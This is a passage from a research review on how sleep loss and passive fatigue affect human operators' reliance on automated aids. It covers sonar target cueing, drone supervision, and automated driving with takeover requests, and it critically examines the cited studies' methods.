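This steeper decline can occur without missing a whole night of sleep. Belhout, Poudevigne and colleagues (2026), in *Regular napping mitigates the onset of cognitive fatigue*, followed people who slept about six hours on weeknights and made up for it at weekends. On Friday mornings, these people did about as well as regular sleepers in the first ten minutes of a half-hour vigilance test, but were slower and had more lapses by the last ten. On Mondays, the groups did not differ reliably. In another test, where people had to hold back from pressing a button at certain signals, the short sleepers already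 made more errors in the first ten minutes, and the gap did not widen. The groups had only 9 to 13 members, and the researchers did not assign anyone to sleep less, so other differences between the groups could have contributed.

### Does complex work really hold up?

*A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables* (Lim and Dinges, 2010) is the largest comparison of the effects of sleep loss on different mental tasks. It pools 70 articles on people who had been awake for roughly one to two days. The table gives the average decline in accuracy, or the average increase in lapses for simple attention, in standard deviations.

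| Ability | Typical test | Harm from sleep loss |
|---|---|---|
| Simple attention | Pressing a button when a signal appears | 0.76 |
| Working memory | Deciding whether an item was in a list just shown | 0.56 |
| Complex attention | Responding to some signals and ignoring others | 0.48 |
| Short-term memory | Recalling a list of words | 0.38 |
| Processing speed | Matching symbols to digits against the clock | 0.25 |
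| Reasoning | Solving logic puzzles | 0.13 |

The last two effects were not statistically significant. *Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance*, a later laboratory study, found a similar pattern, and sleep loss impaired performance on harder versions of a memory task no more than on easier ones. One explanation is that an engaging task holds people's attention, while they have to make an effort to stay attentive during a monotonous one.

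Lim and Dinges warn that complexity alone does not identify the tasks that sleep loss spares. Working memory tests are more complex than many attention tests, yet sleep loss impaired performance on them more. Longer tests show larger effects, but the researchers could not adjust for test length because many articles did not report it. They also excluded studies of decision-making because the outcomes were too varied to combine, so their results do not directly cover the decision whether to believe an aid. They found no general shift towards slower, more accurate responses, which counts against the idea that sleep loss simply makes everyone cautious.

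Learning can also hide the harm. In *Performance on the Robotics On-Board Trainer (ROBoT-r) Spaceflight Simulation*, Wong, Pradhan and colleagues (2020) had nine people practise capturing a spacecraft with a simulated robotic arm during 28 hours awake. Their performance improved slightly while their vigilance got worse. After the researchers adjusted for learning, the improvement disappeared, and people became slower at one level of difficulty. Anyone who tests novices overnight on a new simulation, as Clegg and colleagues did at 5 a.m., faces the same problem.

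Sleep loss does impair performance on some complex tasks. *Effects of cervical transcutaneous Vagus Nerve Stimulation (ctVNS) on military cognitive performance*, a 2025 study, found that performance on a battery of simultaneous tasks fell considerably during a night without sleep, particularly at four and seven in the morning.

A more specific objection is that sleep loss makes it harder to adapt when a rule changes. In *Sleep Deprivation Diminishes Attentional Control Effectiveness and Impairs Flexible Adaptation* (2017), Whitney, Hinson and colleagues taught people to give a special response to one pair of letters, then told them that a different pair was now the target. After more than 31 hours awake, people wrongly gave the special response to the old pair 10.9% of the time, compared with 1.3% for rested people. They understood the new rule but could not keep the old one from interfering.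 Carriers of one gene variant largely kept this flexibility without sleep even though their vigilance declined, which suggests that lapses in vigilance do not fully explain the problem.

When an aid that has been right for hours is suddenly wrong, the operator has to make a similar switch without warning. According to *Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Performance during a Change Signal Task*, sleep loss particularly harms people's responses to unexpected or unannounced changes. But the evidence on flexibility is mixed. Sun, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of sleep deprivation on cognitive flexibility*, reviewed 17 mostly small studies. Eight found that sleep loss reduced flexibility, two found a temporary improvement and six found no significant effect. Two of the six studies that found no significant effect tested hospital doctors after night shifts.

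So the claim that sleep loss does not impair complex work is too broad. In particular, it is uncertain whether people who have lost sleep can still abandon an explanation that has worked all evening.

### Why an alarm changes the result

Clegg and colleagues divide handling a failure into monitoring the system, detecting that something is wrong, diagnosing it and managing the fault. An alarm largely removes the need to watch the system to detect a problem. In AutoCAMS, people took their first diagnostic action 6.7 seconds after the alarm at 5 a.m. and 6.8 seconds after it at 5 p.m.

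The detection rates for the red light give a rough idea of how much this could matter. Suppose an operator who has noticed a fault repairs it correctly 90% of the time, tired or rested. With an alarm that nobody misses, the success rate is 90% in both the afternoon and the early morning. Without the alarm, if operators notice faults as often as people noticed the red light, the rate falls to about 77% in the afternoon and 58% in the early morning. That gap of 19 percentage points would not appear in an experiment that included the alarm, because tired operators repair the faults they notice as well as rested ones do.

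A good alarm is therefore likely to be more useful at night than by day, but a coloured light alone is not enough. The AutoCAMS alarm was a light that turned from green to red, but the aid's message appeared with it and the operator had no moving target to follow. The light that people missed in the battery was unannounced, and they had only ten seconds to respond while doing three other jobs.

The alarm must also keep working when the aid fails, as it did in both AutoCAMS experiments. If a real alarm relied on the same sensor or software as the aid, one fault could disable both, and a tired operator would again have to notice the problem by watching.

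## Naval sonar operators using automatic target cues through 24 hours awake

An automatic cue can help a tired person by showing them where to look, but the software can also miss a target or draw attention to something harmless. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) tested US service members who stayed awake for a day and a night and used a cueing aid that made both kinds of error. Unlike the aids in the AutoCAMS experiments, which each failed once, this one gave wrong cues in every session, so the researchers could track how often people accepted them as the night went on.

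The task simulated a job the volunteers had trained for. An unmanned vehicle scans the ocean floor with sonar, and an operator later scrolls through the images looking for possible threats. Real searches are long and often turn up nothing. The simulation used sonar images from practice missions, with ten realistic targets inserted in each set. Five were of a primary type that mattered most. When operators spotted a target, they drew a box around it, named its type and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. On real missions, these ratings help determine what the navy sends to inspect or neutralise the object.

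The aid drew a dashed circle around anything it classified as the primary type. Operators clicked on the circle and accepted or rejected it. They did not know how accurate the aid was and had to judge this from experience. Smith and colleagues modelled its accuracy on systems in service and kept it constant, but withheld the figure for security reasons.

The sessions began at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day. Half of the operators worked without the aid in the first session and the other half in the second, and everyone had it for the last two. The researchers forbade caffeine and naps. They analysed data from 36 of the 41 participants because they could not confirm that the other five had stayed awake. This may have excluded some of the people who coped worst.

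### Wrong cues accepted and right cues rejected

Smith and colleagues define misuse as the share of the aid's wrong cues that an operator accepted, counting only the cues the operator saw. Disuse is the share of the aid's correct cues that the operator rejected. Misuse is therefore a rate of commission errors, which is 1 − *c* × *d* in the earlier formula.

The misuse and disuse rates are most useful together. If tired people deferred more to the aid, they would accept more cues, both correct and incorrect, so misuse would rise and disuse would fall. If they became wary of it, the opposite would happen. If they were as willing to accept cues as before but worse at telling a target from a rock, both rates would rise.

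| Measure, with the aid | Alert (7 a.m. or 6 p.m.) | 12:30 a.m. | 7 a.m. next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness, from 1 to 9 | 4.1 | 6.4 | 8.1 |
| Misuse: wrong cues accepted | 26.8% | 21.2% | 23.1% |
| Disuse: right cues rejected | 21.7% | 17.4% | 19.4% |
| Primary targets found | 79.4% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| Search time | 103 min | 84 min | 73 min |
| How well confidence tracked accuracy | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
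| Trust in the aid, from 1 to 7 | 3.40 | 3.20 | 2.91 |

None of the three patterns appeared. By the last session the operators were struggling to stay alert, but both error rates were slightly lower than when the operators were rested.

Smith and colleagues conclude that neither the disuse rate nor the misuse rate changed with fatigue, but the evidence is much stronger for disuse. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For disuse, "no change" predicted the data almost ten times better than "some change". For misuse the ratio was 1.01, so the two hypotheses predicted the data about equally well.

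Misuse fell by 3.7 percentage points between the alert and final sessions, but the true change may have been anywhere from a fall of about ten points to a rise of about three, so a large rise is unlikely. This range assumes standard deviations of 16 and 12 points, not the 1.6 and 1.2 printed in the paper. The printed figures can't be right, because with so little spread among 36 people, a fall of nearly four points would have been overwhelming evidence of a change. A slipped decimal point is likely, since the paper also gives the spread of the baseline hit rate as 26.1% in one place and 2.6% in another.

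This differs from the Berlin experiment, where tired students followed the wrong diagnosis less often than alert ones. One possible reason is that the Berlin aid had made no mistakes until then, whereas the sonar aid kept making them, so even rested operators had a reason to examine each circle. The sonar operators also already had the evidence they needed on the screen, where they could zoom in on an object or measure it.

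Smith and colleagues did not report how long operators spent on each cue or how often they used those tools, so the results show what operators accepted but not how thoroughly they checked. There is even less evidence on omission errors. The aid marked a high proportion of the five primary targets, which left few unmarked ones for an operator to overlook, and the published hit rates do not separate marked from unmarked targets.

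### Practice grew along with fatigue

All the operators did the sessions in the same order, so they were most practised when they were most tired. The alert figures in the table average two groups, and separating them shows how much practice could have affected the results.

| Measure, with the aid | 7 a.m., first session (half the operators) | 6 p.m., second session (other half) | 12:30 a.m. (all) | 7 a.m. next day (all) |
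|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong cues accepted | 30.9% | 22.7% | 21.2% | 23.1% |
| Search time | 112 min | 94 min | 84 min | 73 min |
| How well confidence tracked accuracy | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Operators who used the aid in their first session accepted 31% of its wrong cues. Those who had already done one search without it accepted 23%, about the same as all operators did later when tired. Most of the apparent improvement overnight may therefore come from beginners learning what a target looks like. The difference between the two groups was uncertain, but the groups were about equally sleepy, so fatigue is unlikely to explain it.

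Search time fell for similar reasons. Without the aid, one group averaged 105 minutes in the first morning session and the other averaged 73 minutes in the evening, before anyone had lost sleep. The aided operators took just as long the next morning as the evening group had. Some operators may also have hurried through the last session because they could go home when they finished.

Smith and colleagues put more weight on the decline in how well confidence tracked accuracy. Their score is the chance that an operator was more confident about a randomly chosen correct detection than about a randomly chosen false alarm, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 means that confidence did not distinguish the two, and 1 means that it separated them perfectly. The score fell from 0.75 to 0.70 because average confidence in false alarms rose from 2.11 to 2.46, while confidence in correct detections stayed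 at about 3.6.

If fatigue caused this decline, it would matter even though the operators found as many targets as before, because a commander is more likely to send a vehicle to investigate a rock when the mistaken report has a higher confidence rating. But the group who first used the aid at 6 p.m. already scored 0.71 while alert, so the decline may be partly due to the order of sessions. The evidence for the decline was also only moderate, with a Bayes factor of about 5 between the alert and final sessions.

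### Did the aid protect performance?

The researchers had predicted that the aid would protect operators against the effects of fatigue. The steady hit rate is consistent with this prediction but does not establish it, because nobody searched without the aid while tired. To show protection, researchers would have to compare tired operators with and without the aid, and find that it helped them more than it helped rested operators.

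Automatic cues made almost no difference among rested operators, who found 79.4% of the primary targets with them and 78.7% without them. As a hypothetical example, suppose practice adds eight percentage points to the hit rate by the fourth session. If fatigue takes away eight points and the cues have no effect, the hit rate stays at 79%. It also stays at 79% if fatigue takes away 15 points and the cues restore seven. Smith and colleagues' data cannot distinguish these two cases.

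An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, Dunn and colleagues (2023), is evidence against the idea that the aid protected performance from sleep loss. According to Smith and colleagues, operators in that experiment did the same kind of search without an aid over a similar period awake, and they also maintained their performance and became faster. Smith and colleagues therefore think that expertise and practice probably kept the hit rate steady, and do not attribute it to the aid.

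The hit rate is also a coarse measure. Each session had only five primary targets, so missing one more lowers an operator's score by 20 percentage points, and a modest decline could be hard to see in the average across 36 people. The false-alarm rate, which fell from 82% to 73%, is harder still to interpret because it leaves out all the rocks that operators rightly ignored. Smith and colleagues counted a correct rejection only when an operator correctly labelled one of the other targets or rejected a wrong cue. The rate therefore does not mean that operators flagged most of the harmless objects they passed.

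### Less trust, but no less reliance

After each session with the aid, operators filled in a trust questionnaire. Their trust score averaged six items, such as whether the aid was dependable and whether they had confidence in it. It fell from 3.40 when they were alert to 2.91 in the last session, a drop of about 0.4 standard deviations. The evidence for the drop was strong (Bayes factor 25). A separate distrust score, which included suspicion and wariness, did not change.

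Operators accepted 78% of the correct cues when alert and 81% in the last session, even though their trust in the aid had fallen. There are several possible reasons why reliance did not fall with trust. The questionnaire asked about the aid in general, but each decision concerned one object that the operator could see, and someone who thinks the aid is poor will still accept a circle around an obvious target. The software also made operators respond to each circle they clicked on, so sceptical operators could not save effort by ignoring a circle once they had clicked on it. Finally, people choose between an aid's judgement and their own, so a tired operator who trusts both a little less may go on accepting the same cues.

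Fatigue may not have caused the fall in trust. By the last session, every operator had seen the aid make mistakes in three long searches, and a rested person might have lost trust in it too. Smith and colleagues take the unchanged ratings of familiarity with the aid as a sign that fatigue was responsible. That argument is weak, because people can see a system fail many more times without feeling more familiar with it. In their conclusion, they attribute the decline to "fatigue and/or use".

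Fatigue might also change how people's trust responds to mistakes. Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested 22 US Army drone operators in the evening, after a duty day that began at about 5:30 a.m. Half had an aid that identified targets with 90% accuracy, and half had one with 70% accuracy. The two groups' trust scores differed by 0.41 points among the least tired operators and by 5.02 points among the most tired, who trusted the better aid more and the worse aid less than the least tired did.

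On that account, exhausted operators pay more attention to how well the aid performs, rather than becoming generally more or less trusting. The evidence is thin, though. Splitting 22 people by aid and by three levels of fatigue leaves fewer than four per group on average, and scores on two standard trust questionnaires showed no overall difference between the aids. Wilson and colleagues measured fatigue for this analysis after the mission, so an hour with a frustrating aid could have made people feel more tired.

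Research on people who work alongside robots also gives reasons not to treat questionnaires as a substitute for measuring behaviour. Texas A&M University's *ISEN tracking trust in human robot work interactions* (2022) describes a study in which a robot's reliability and people's stated trust were associated with different brain activity. Ranjana Mehta, one of the researchers, concluded that stated trust alone does not show how trusting behaviour will develop. Hopko, Mehta and Pagilla (2023) extended this approach to fatigue, recording performance and heart rate as well as survey answers while varying the robot's reliability. An earlier 16-person experiment, *Effect of Cognitive Fatigue, Operator Sex, and Robot Assistance on Task Performance* (Hopko, Khurana and colleagues, 2021), dealt with performance, workload and awareness of the situation, which do not show whether a tired person accepts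 a robot's mistakes.

### A completed trial without published results

Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston ran a trial on sleep loss, trust and the use of automation from April 2016 to May 2018, with 22 healthy volunteers who had experience in engineering or programming. According to its registry entry, *Quantifying and Developing Countermeasures for the Effect of Fatigue-Related Stressors on Automation*, the trial aimed to develop automation that adapts to a sleep-deprived operator and to examine how trust relates to its appropriate use. The volunteers supervised simulated robots six times over 72 hours: once before sleep deprivation, four times during it and once afterwards.

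Searches found no published paper reporting the trial's results. The registry entry reproduced on trials.co, last updated in July 2018, contains no results, and a summary based on an August 2026 export from the registry mentions none. Results may exist in a thesis or a conference talk under another title, but the trial cannot currently count as evidence for or against greater reliance. Even a published paper might not settle whether reliance increased, because the registered outcomes were the time people took, the number of tasks they completed and the resources they used. They did not include trust, although the title and aims mentioned it. There was also no rested comparison group, so practice and fatigue would again have increased together.

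*Strategy Development Pilot Study of Sleep-Restricted Operators Using Small Satellites with Displays* (Schneider, Saenz-Otero and colleagues, 2018) reports a related pilot study, not the trial's missing results. The two are easy to confuse because the paper acknowledges a grant whose number also appears in the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, and the trial's lead investigator, Elizabeth Klerman, is a co-author. But the pilot tested only eight people, who slept at home and had short nights rather than no sleep.

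The volunteers steered two small satellites around simulated debris on a laboratory floor, once after three nights with nine hours in bed and once after three nights with about four. A basic display showed where everything was. An enhanced one also showed where the satellites would be three, six and nine seconds later, and warned of objects that were too close. The task was so hard that only 12 trials ended without a collision or a satellite leaving the area.

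Short sleep had no clear effect overall, but the order of the sessions seemed to matter. In the second session, people who had started rested and were now short of sleep kept the satellites going for an average of 56 seconds, compared with 43 seconds for those who had started short of sleep and were now rested. Only the group that started rested benefited from the enhanced display when judging which way the satellites were moving. With four people in each order, one or two skilled volunteers could have produced these differences.

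Schneider and colleagues suggest that people need sleep to learn how a complex system works and how to use its help. The sonar operators had all slept before they first used their aid, and by the time they were exhausted they had hours of experience with its mistakes. Someone who first uses an aid after a week of short nights would have to learn to recognize its errors while already impaired, and might accept many more of them.

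## Simulated drives and drone supervision that tire people by giving them little to do

Monitoring automation can cause passive fatigue, so tiredness may be a result of using automation as well as a reason for using it. Researchers have studied this mostly in simulations of drone control and in driving simulators, where they can switch off a car's automation shortly before an emergency.

### Why doing very little is tiring

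In their 2001 chapter *Active and passive fatigue states*, Paula Desmond and Peter Hancock contrasted passive fatigue with active fatigue, which comes from constant adjustment, such as steering and braking in heavy traffic. A lorry driver on a straight, empty road can develop passive fatigue even if cruise control is the only automation. Automation that reduces a driver's work should relieve active fatigue but may make passive fatigue worse.

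Researchers disagree about why monitoring is tiring. Some blame underload, meaning that the task demands too little. The Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, in *Do road users get tired sooner when workload is low?*, attributes passive fatigue to having too little to do rather than too little to look at. One version of the underload explanation is that a person's attention capacity shrinks to fit an easy task, so less is available if the task suddenly becomes hard.

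Others think people try less hard because they misjudge how much effort an easy task needs or become reluctant to make it. This is similar to Hockey's theory, in which people lower their goals. The psychologist Joel Warm argued instead that sustained watching is hard mental work that drains a limited supply of attention.

The last two explanations make different predictions. If tired people have run out of attention, they should do worst on hard tasks, but if they have withdrawn effort, they should do worst on easy ones, because a hard task prompts them to try again. *Active and Passive Fatigue in Simulated Driving* (Saxby, Matthews and colleagues, 2013) describes a 2002 simulator study by Matthews and Desmond in which tired drivers steered less accurately on straight stretches but not on curves, which supports withdrawn effort. However, in standard vigilance tests, people's ability to detect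 signals declines more when the task is harder, as Warm's theory predicts. Both processes may be real, and their importance may depend on the job.

### Wind gusts and a car that drives itself

Saxby and colleagues tried to produce each kind of fatigue separately. They gave 108 students a simulated drive lasting 10, 30 or 50 minutes. For one group, frequent gusts of wind forced them to keep correcting their steering and speed. For another, the car controlled both, and the drivers only had to watch two red diamonds on the screen and respond if one changed to an arrow, signaling that the automation had failed, which never happened. A third group drove normally.

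The main measure of fatigue was task engagement, a questionnaire score for energy, interest and concentration. It fell in all three groups, but most in the automated car, and it was lower after 50 minutes than after 10. Engagement fell even though the researchers had varied the scenery to limit boredom, which supports SWOV's point about having too little to do. The drivers in the wind reported the most workload and distress but finished more engaged than those who drove normally, so "active fatigue" in this experiment was closer to stress than to tiredness.

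A second experiment tested how quickly people reacted to a hazard. After 10 or 30 minutes of the same kinds of driving, 168 students drove by hand for four minutes on a straight road without wind. About two and a half minutes in, a parked van pulled out in front of them.

| Previous drive | Average time to brake |
|---|---|
| Wind gusts | 1.16 s |
| Normal driving | 1.22 s |
| Full automation | 1.38 s |

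Drivers took 0.16 seconds longer to brake after automation than after normal driving, which at 60 miles per hour amounts to just over four metres. The braking times exclude 11 people who never braked. Most drivers in every group hit the van, including all 28 who had spent half an hour in the automated car.

On a questionnaire about how they coped, the slower drivers, who were in the automated car, reported concentrating on the task about as much as those who drove normally, so they had not simply given up. Saxby and colleagues suggest that gusts of wind keep reminding drivers of their goal, whereas people who only monitor get no such reminders and gradually lose sight of it. If so, the loss of effort may not be a choice, and telling people to try harder may not fix it for long.

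### Was fatigue really the cause?

Lack of practice could also explain the slow braking. Before the van appeared, people in the automated group had driven the simulator by hand only during a three-minute practice session and for the two and a half minutes after the automation ended. The others had driven it for 10 or 30 minutes more. The automated group kept a steadier lane position than the wind group, so they had not forgotten how to steer, but steady steering doesn't show that they were equally practiced at emergency braking, which is a different skill.

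A later experiment makes this explanation more plausible. In *Fatigue and Secondary Media Impacts in the Automated Vehicle* (2023), 180 students drove for 40 minutes with no automation, with automatic speed control only, or with full automation. Everyone then drove by hand, and two minutes later a van pulled out. Both kinds of automation slowed braking. Three of the 60 drivers who had no automation never braked, compared with 10 of 60 after speed control and 13 of 60 after full automation.

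Yet people who had used automation did not report being more tired than the manual drivers. The only reliable difference was that full automation spared them some muscle fatigue. Playing a trivia game or talking on the phone during the drive reduced tiredness but did not speed up braking. The researchers suggest that fatigue builds up faster in an automated car but levels off at about the same point as in manual driving. They still attribute the slow braking to fatigue. But the drivers with speed control had been kept busy steering the whole time, and they may have braked slowly because they had not used the pedals for 40 minutes.

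Attention may also fall before fatigue has time to develop. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* used the brain's electrical responses to measure drivers' attention and found signs that it had fallen after as little as five minutes of automated driving. The researchers distinguish this from the mental fatigue of a long drive, which developed with or without automation. Slow reactions after automated driving could therefore come from underload, lack of practice or fatigue, and a driver who feels wide awake could still react slowly.

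Longer periods of automation seem to make people sleepy. Coyne, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of prolonged conditionally automated driving on fatigue, physiological activity*, studied conditional automation (Level 3), in which the car drives itself within limits and the driver only has to respond to requests to take over. Volunteers in a simulator drove manually for a baseline period, did a memory task while the car drove, and sat through 50 minutes of automated driving with no other task. They were most fatigued after the 50-minute drive. Four in five showed signs of sleepiness, and almost half had to make an effort to stay awake. Their heart rates also fell and they blinked more often.

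People were less tired during the memory task, which suggests that inactivity caused part of the fatigue. But the comparison with baseline does not show whether the fatigue came from automation or from the passage of time, and in the 2023 experiment people who drove manually became just as tired. *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (2024) reports more evidence of fatigue and underload in conditional automation, this time from a test-track experiment that measured brain activity.

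Results from real roads fit the underload account less well. They concern partial automation (Level 2), in which the car steers and controls speed but the driver must watch the road throughout. The AAA Foundation, a US road-safety charity, found in *Drivers Arousal and Workload Under Partial Vehicle Automation* that drivers new to such systems kept their attention on the road. But these drivers had been trained and had a researcher in the car, and the foundation's other work suggests that people become more distracted once the novelty wears off.

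Cooper (2024) found signs that partial automation increased drivers' workload. Thirty commuters responded more slowly to a test signal with the automation on than when driving manually. Six weeks of practice reduced the difference on the simpler of two motorways but not on the more complex one. Supervising a car in difficult traffic may add work, because the driver has to predict both the traffic and how the car will respond. Cooper treats slow responses as a sign of too much work, but Saxby and colleagues attribute them to too little. Brain-wave measures didn't resolve this, because they showed no effect of automation in either direction.

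### When drivers can choose automation

Neubauer, Matthews, Langheim and Saxby (2012), in *Fatigue and Voluntary Utilization of Automation in Simulated Driving*, let drivers choose whether to use automation instead of assigning it, as the researchers did in Saxby's experiments. Their study is one of the few direct tests of whether tired people use automation more.

*Task-Induced Fatigue, Operator Engagement and the Control of Attention*, a set of presentation slides by Matthews, describes an experiment in which 184 participants drove for 35 minutes. Ninety-three could switch on full automation for five minutes at a time, and the rest had no automation. Forty-four of those with the option used it.

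Having the option to use automation did not protect drivers from fatigue or distress, and drivers with the option were slower to steer away from a sudden hazard. Among them, distress rose more in those who used the automation than in those who did not. Matthews suggests a possible vicious cycle, but the users had chosen to automate, so they may have been more prone to distress from the start. A personality questionnaire gives this explanation some support, because people who tend to tire when driving were especially likely to become fatigued and stressed if they used the automation.

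Accounts conflict on whether tired drivers were more likely to choose automation. Wohleber's *Vigilance and Automation* (2019), which Matthews co-wrote, cites the experiment as evidence that fatigued drivers were more likely to switch automation on. But Matthews's slides, and those for another Matthews talk, *Accounting for Fatigue in Systems Design and Operations*, link greater use to "engagement" before the drive. Since low engagement is this group's main sign of fatigue, the slides taken literally mean that less tired drivers used automation more.

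The slides probably left out the word "low". A vicious cycle makes most sense if people turn to automation when they already feel bad and then feel worse. The journal article's statement is also clearer than a few words on a slide. The experiment probably did find that tired drivers used automation more, but it is weak support for a general rule.

Even then, fatigue might not have caused the choice. The researchers measured how tired people were on arrival but did not make some of them tired and keep others rested. In the 2023 experiment, drivers who disliked driving were already more tired before they started. They might have switched on automation because they disliked driving, whether or not they were tired.

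The same problem would affect data from real vehicles. Suppose a haulage company finds that the drivers who use automated steering most are also the drowsiest. They may switch it on because they are drowsy, or it may make them drowsy. Empty roads at night could also cause both. As *Fatigue, automation and autonomy* points out, fatigue and automation can each influence the other, so a correlation does not show which came first. Experiments that assign automation at random, as Saxby and colleagues did, can show how it affects drivers. To test how fatigue affects the use of automation, researchers would have to tire a randomly chosen group of drivers and then offer everyone the same automation.

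### Supervising four drones for two hours

Turning on an automatic driver is different from believing what an aid recommends. Wohleber, Calhoun and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact Of Automation Reliability And Operator Fatigue On Performance And Reliance*, studied how people's use of recommendations changes as a dull task goes on. They reported the results in more detail in the 2019 paper.

In the experiment, 131 students supervised four simulated drones for two hours. About once a minute, they received an image to judge. In half the images, they counted green diamonds among other shapes. In the other half, they decided whether an aid had correctly marked enemy tanks, which looked only slightly different from friendly ones. The aid recommended an answer for every image, which the student could confirm or change. It was right 87% of the time for one group and 60% for the other. The students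 also had a few minor jobs, such as answering radio calls, but the researchers deliberately kept the workload low.

The researchers predicted, from Hockey's work on effort, that students would confirm more recommendations as they tired, because confirming without examining the image would have taken the least effort. The students' engagement scores did fall, by 1.3 standard deviations, but they confirmed fewer of the recommendations about tanks as time went on, especially if the aid was unreliable. Confirmations of the recommendations about diamonds showed no clear trend. Students' engagement at the end was not reliably related to how many recommendations they had confirmed in the second hour.

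Wohleber and colleagues suggest that evaluating the aid felt like an extra task, so tired students increasingly ignored it. They may instead have learned from experience how often it was wrong. As in the sonar experiment, everyone grew more tired and more experienced at the same time. Some scepticism would have been sensible, since a review of 20 studies found that aids less than about 70% reliable are worse than no aid.

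The share of recommendations that people confirm cannot separate these explanations, because it counts correct and incorrect advice together. Accuracy can help, since each tank decision had only two possible answers. The figures below are invented and assume 100 recommendations from the unreliable aid, 60 right and 40 wrong.

| Invented case | Right advice confirmed | Wrong advice confirmed | Total confirmed | Correct decisions |
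|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the session | 52 | 20 | 72 | 72 |
| Student learns to spot the aid's errors | 52 | 10 | 62 | 82 |
| Student starts rejecting good advice | 42 | 20 | 62 | 62 |

The total number of confirmations falls by the same amount in both later cases, but decisions improve in one and get worse in the other. In the real experiment, students with the unreliable aid judged tanks less accurately between 45 and 105 minutes than at the start. This suggests that they were rejecting good advice rather than getting better at catching errors. However, students also let more images expire without opening them after the first 45 minutes. If the researchers counted those as unconfirmed, confirmations would have fallen even if students treated the advice as before.

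Accuracy returned to its starting level in the last 15 minutes. Students could see on a map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes, and may have made a final effort. The recovery is some evidence that they had been trying less hard, since it would be surprising if their attention had simply run out. Wohleber and colleagues think that both happened, with attention slowly declining and a late burst of motivation making up for the loss. In an earlier experiment with the same simulator, people also used the aid less when they had too much to do, so low reliance does not necessarily indicate boredom.

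The drone and driving results can both be true because relying on automation saves a driver more work than it saves a drone operator. A driver who switches on full automation can stop steering and braking for five minutes, while an operator who confirms a recommendation saves only a few seconds of looking before the next image arrives. Tired people may be more willing to hand over a whole task without being more willing to accept individual recommendations.

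## Sleepy drivers and requests to take back control

With partial automation (Level 2), the car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road throughout. With conditional automation (Level 3), the driver only has to respond to a takeover request, the signal to resume control.

Sleepiness is dangerous at different moments in Level 2 and Level 3 cars. A Level 2 system can drift out of its lane or miss a stationary lorry without warning, so every lapse of attention carries some risk. At 120 km/h, a car travels 67 metres if its driver's eyes close for two seconds. In a Level 3 car, the same two seconds usually don't matter, and if they coincide with a takeover request, they use up only part of the warning time. However, a Level 3 driver is allowed to stop watching the road, which makes it easier to fall fully asleep.

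The AutoCAMS experiments are a better guide to Level 3 than to Level 2, because an alarm signalled every fault. Sleepy operators responded to it promptly, but they had been busy with other tasks and were awake when it came on.

### An hour in an automated car with nothing to do

*Asleep at the automated wheel* (Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues, 2019) compared manual driving with conditional automation in a simulator in Braunschweig, Germany. *Tiredness and level 3*, a report from the German insurers' accident research institute (UDV), describes the method in more detail.

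Sixty people aged 18 to 87 took part. Half slept at most five hours the night before and came to the laboratory between 8 p.m. and midnight. The other half slept normally, averaging nearly eight hours, and came during the day. In each half, 15 people drove by hand and 15 had a car that steered, braked and overtook by itself. The researchers told the drivers with automation that they did not have to monitor it constantly, because it would warn them whenever they had to take over. But they could not bring a phone and had nothing to do except watch the road.

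The researchers watched each driver's face and upper body through an infrared camera. For one minute in every five, they counted signs of tiredness, such as yawns and long blinks, and converted the count into a rating from 0 (alert) to 8 (extremely tired). A driver at level 3, the start of moderate tiredness, might stare without blinking or close their eyes for up to a second. When someone who had slept too little reached that level, the researchers triggered a takeover request, but never in the first 15 minutes. People who had slept normally drove for about an hour before the request, however tired they looked.

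| Average tiredness rating | 10 min | 20 min | 35 min | 55 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation, short sleep | 2.1 | 3.7 | – | – |
| Automation, normal sleep | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Manual, short sleep | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | – |
| Manual, normal sleep | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

A dash means that at least half of the group had already become moderately tired and finished the drive. *Asleep behind the automated wheel*, an earlier conference abstract by Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues, reports that the short sleepers took about 25 minutes to become moderately tired with automation and 40 without. UDV gives about 20 minutes with automation, and ratings made every five minutes are too infrequent to show which figure is closer.

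After 35 minutes, drivers who had slept normally but used automation looked more tired than short sleepers driving by hand. The gap is probably smaller than it appears in the table, because the later averages for the short sleepers exclude those who had already become tired and stopped.

The rating scale may also exaggerate the effect of automation. It treats sitting upright with both hands high on the wheel as a sign of alertness and resting the head as a sign of tiredness, but someone whose car is steering can slouch without being sleepy. The raters ran the sessions, so they probably knew who had automation. Neither problem explains why several drivers with automation closed their eyes for long periods or fell asleep.

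UDV concludes that a Level 3 drive with no other activity should last no longer than 15 minutes. That limit is more precise than the evidence allows, because it is based on a rise in the ratings between 10 and 15 minutes in groups of 15 people. The general finding that many drivers cannot stay alert for an hour in these conditions is much better supported.

### A smaller effect on a real motorway

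Ahlström, Zemblys and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of partially automated driving on the development of driver sleepiness*, found a much weaker effect on a Swedish motorway. They compared manual driving with partial automation in 89 drivers, both by day after a full night's sleep and at night after sleep loss. Drivers were much sleepier at night, judging by their own ratings, their eyes and their heart rates. Automation added only slightly to their sleepiness ratings, though it also lengthened blinks and slowed the heart. It had little or no harmful effect on alert drivers during the day.

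Two things may explain the difference from Braunschweig. The Swedish drivers had to keep watching the road, whereas the Braunschweig drivers were allowed to stop watching. Real traffic is also more dangerous than simulated traffic, which gives people a stronger reason to stay awake. Because the studies differed in both respects, it is impossible to say how much each one mattered.

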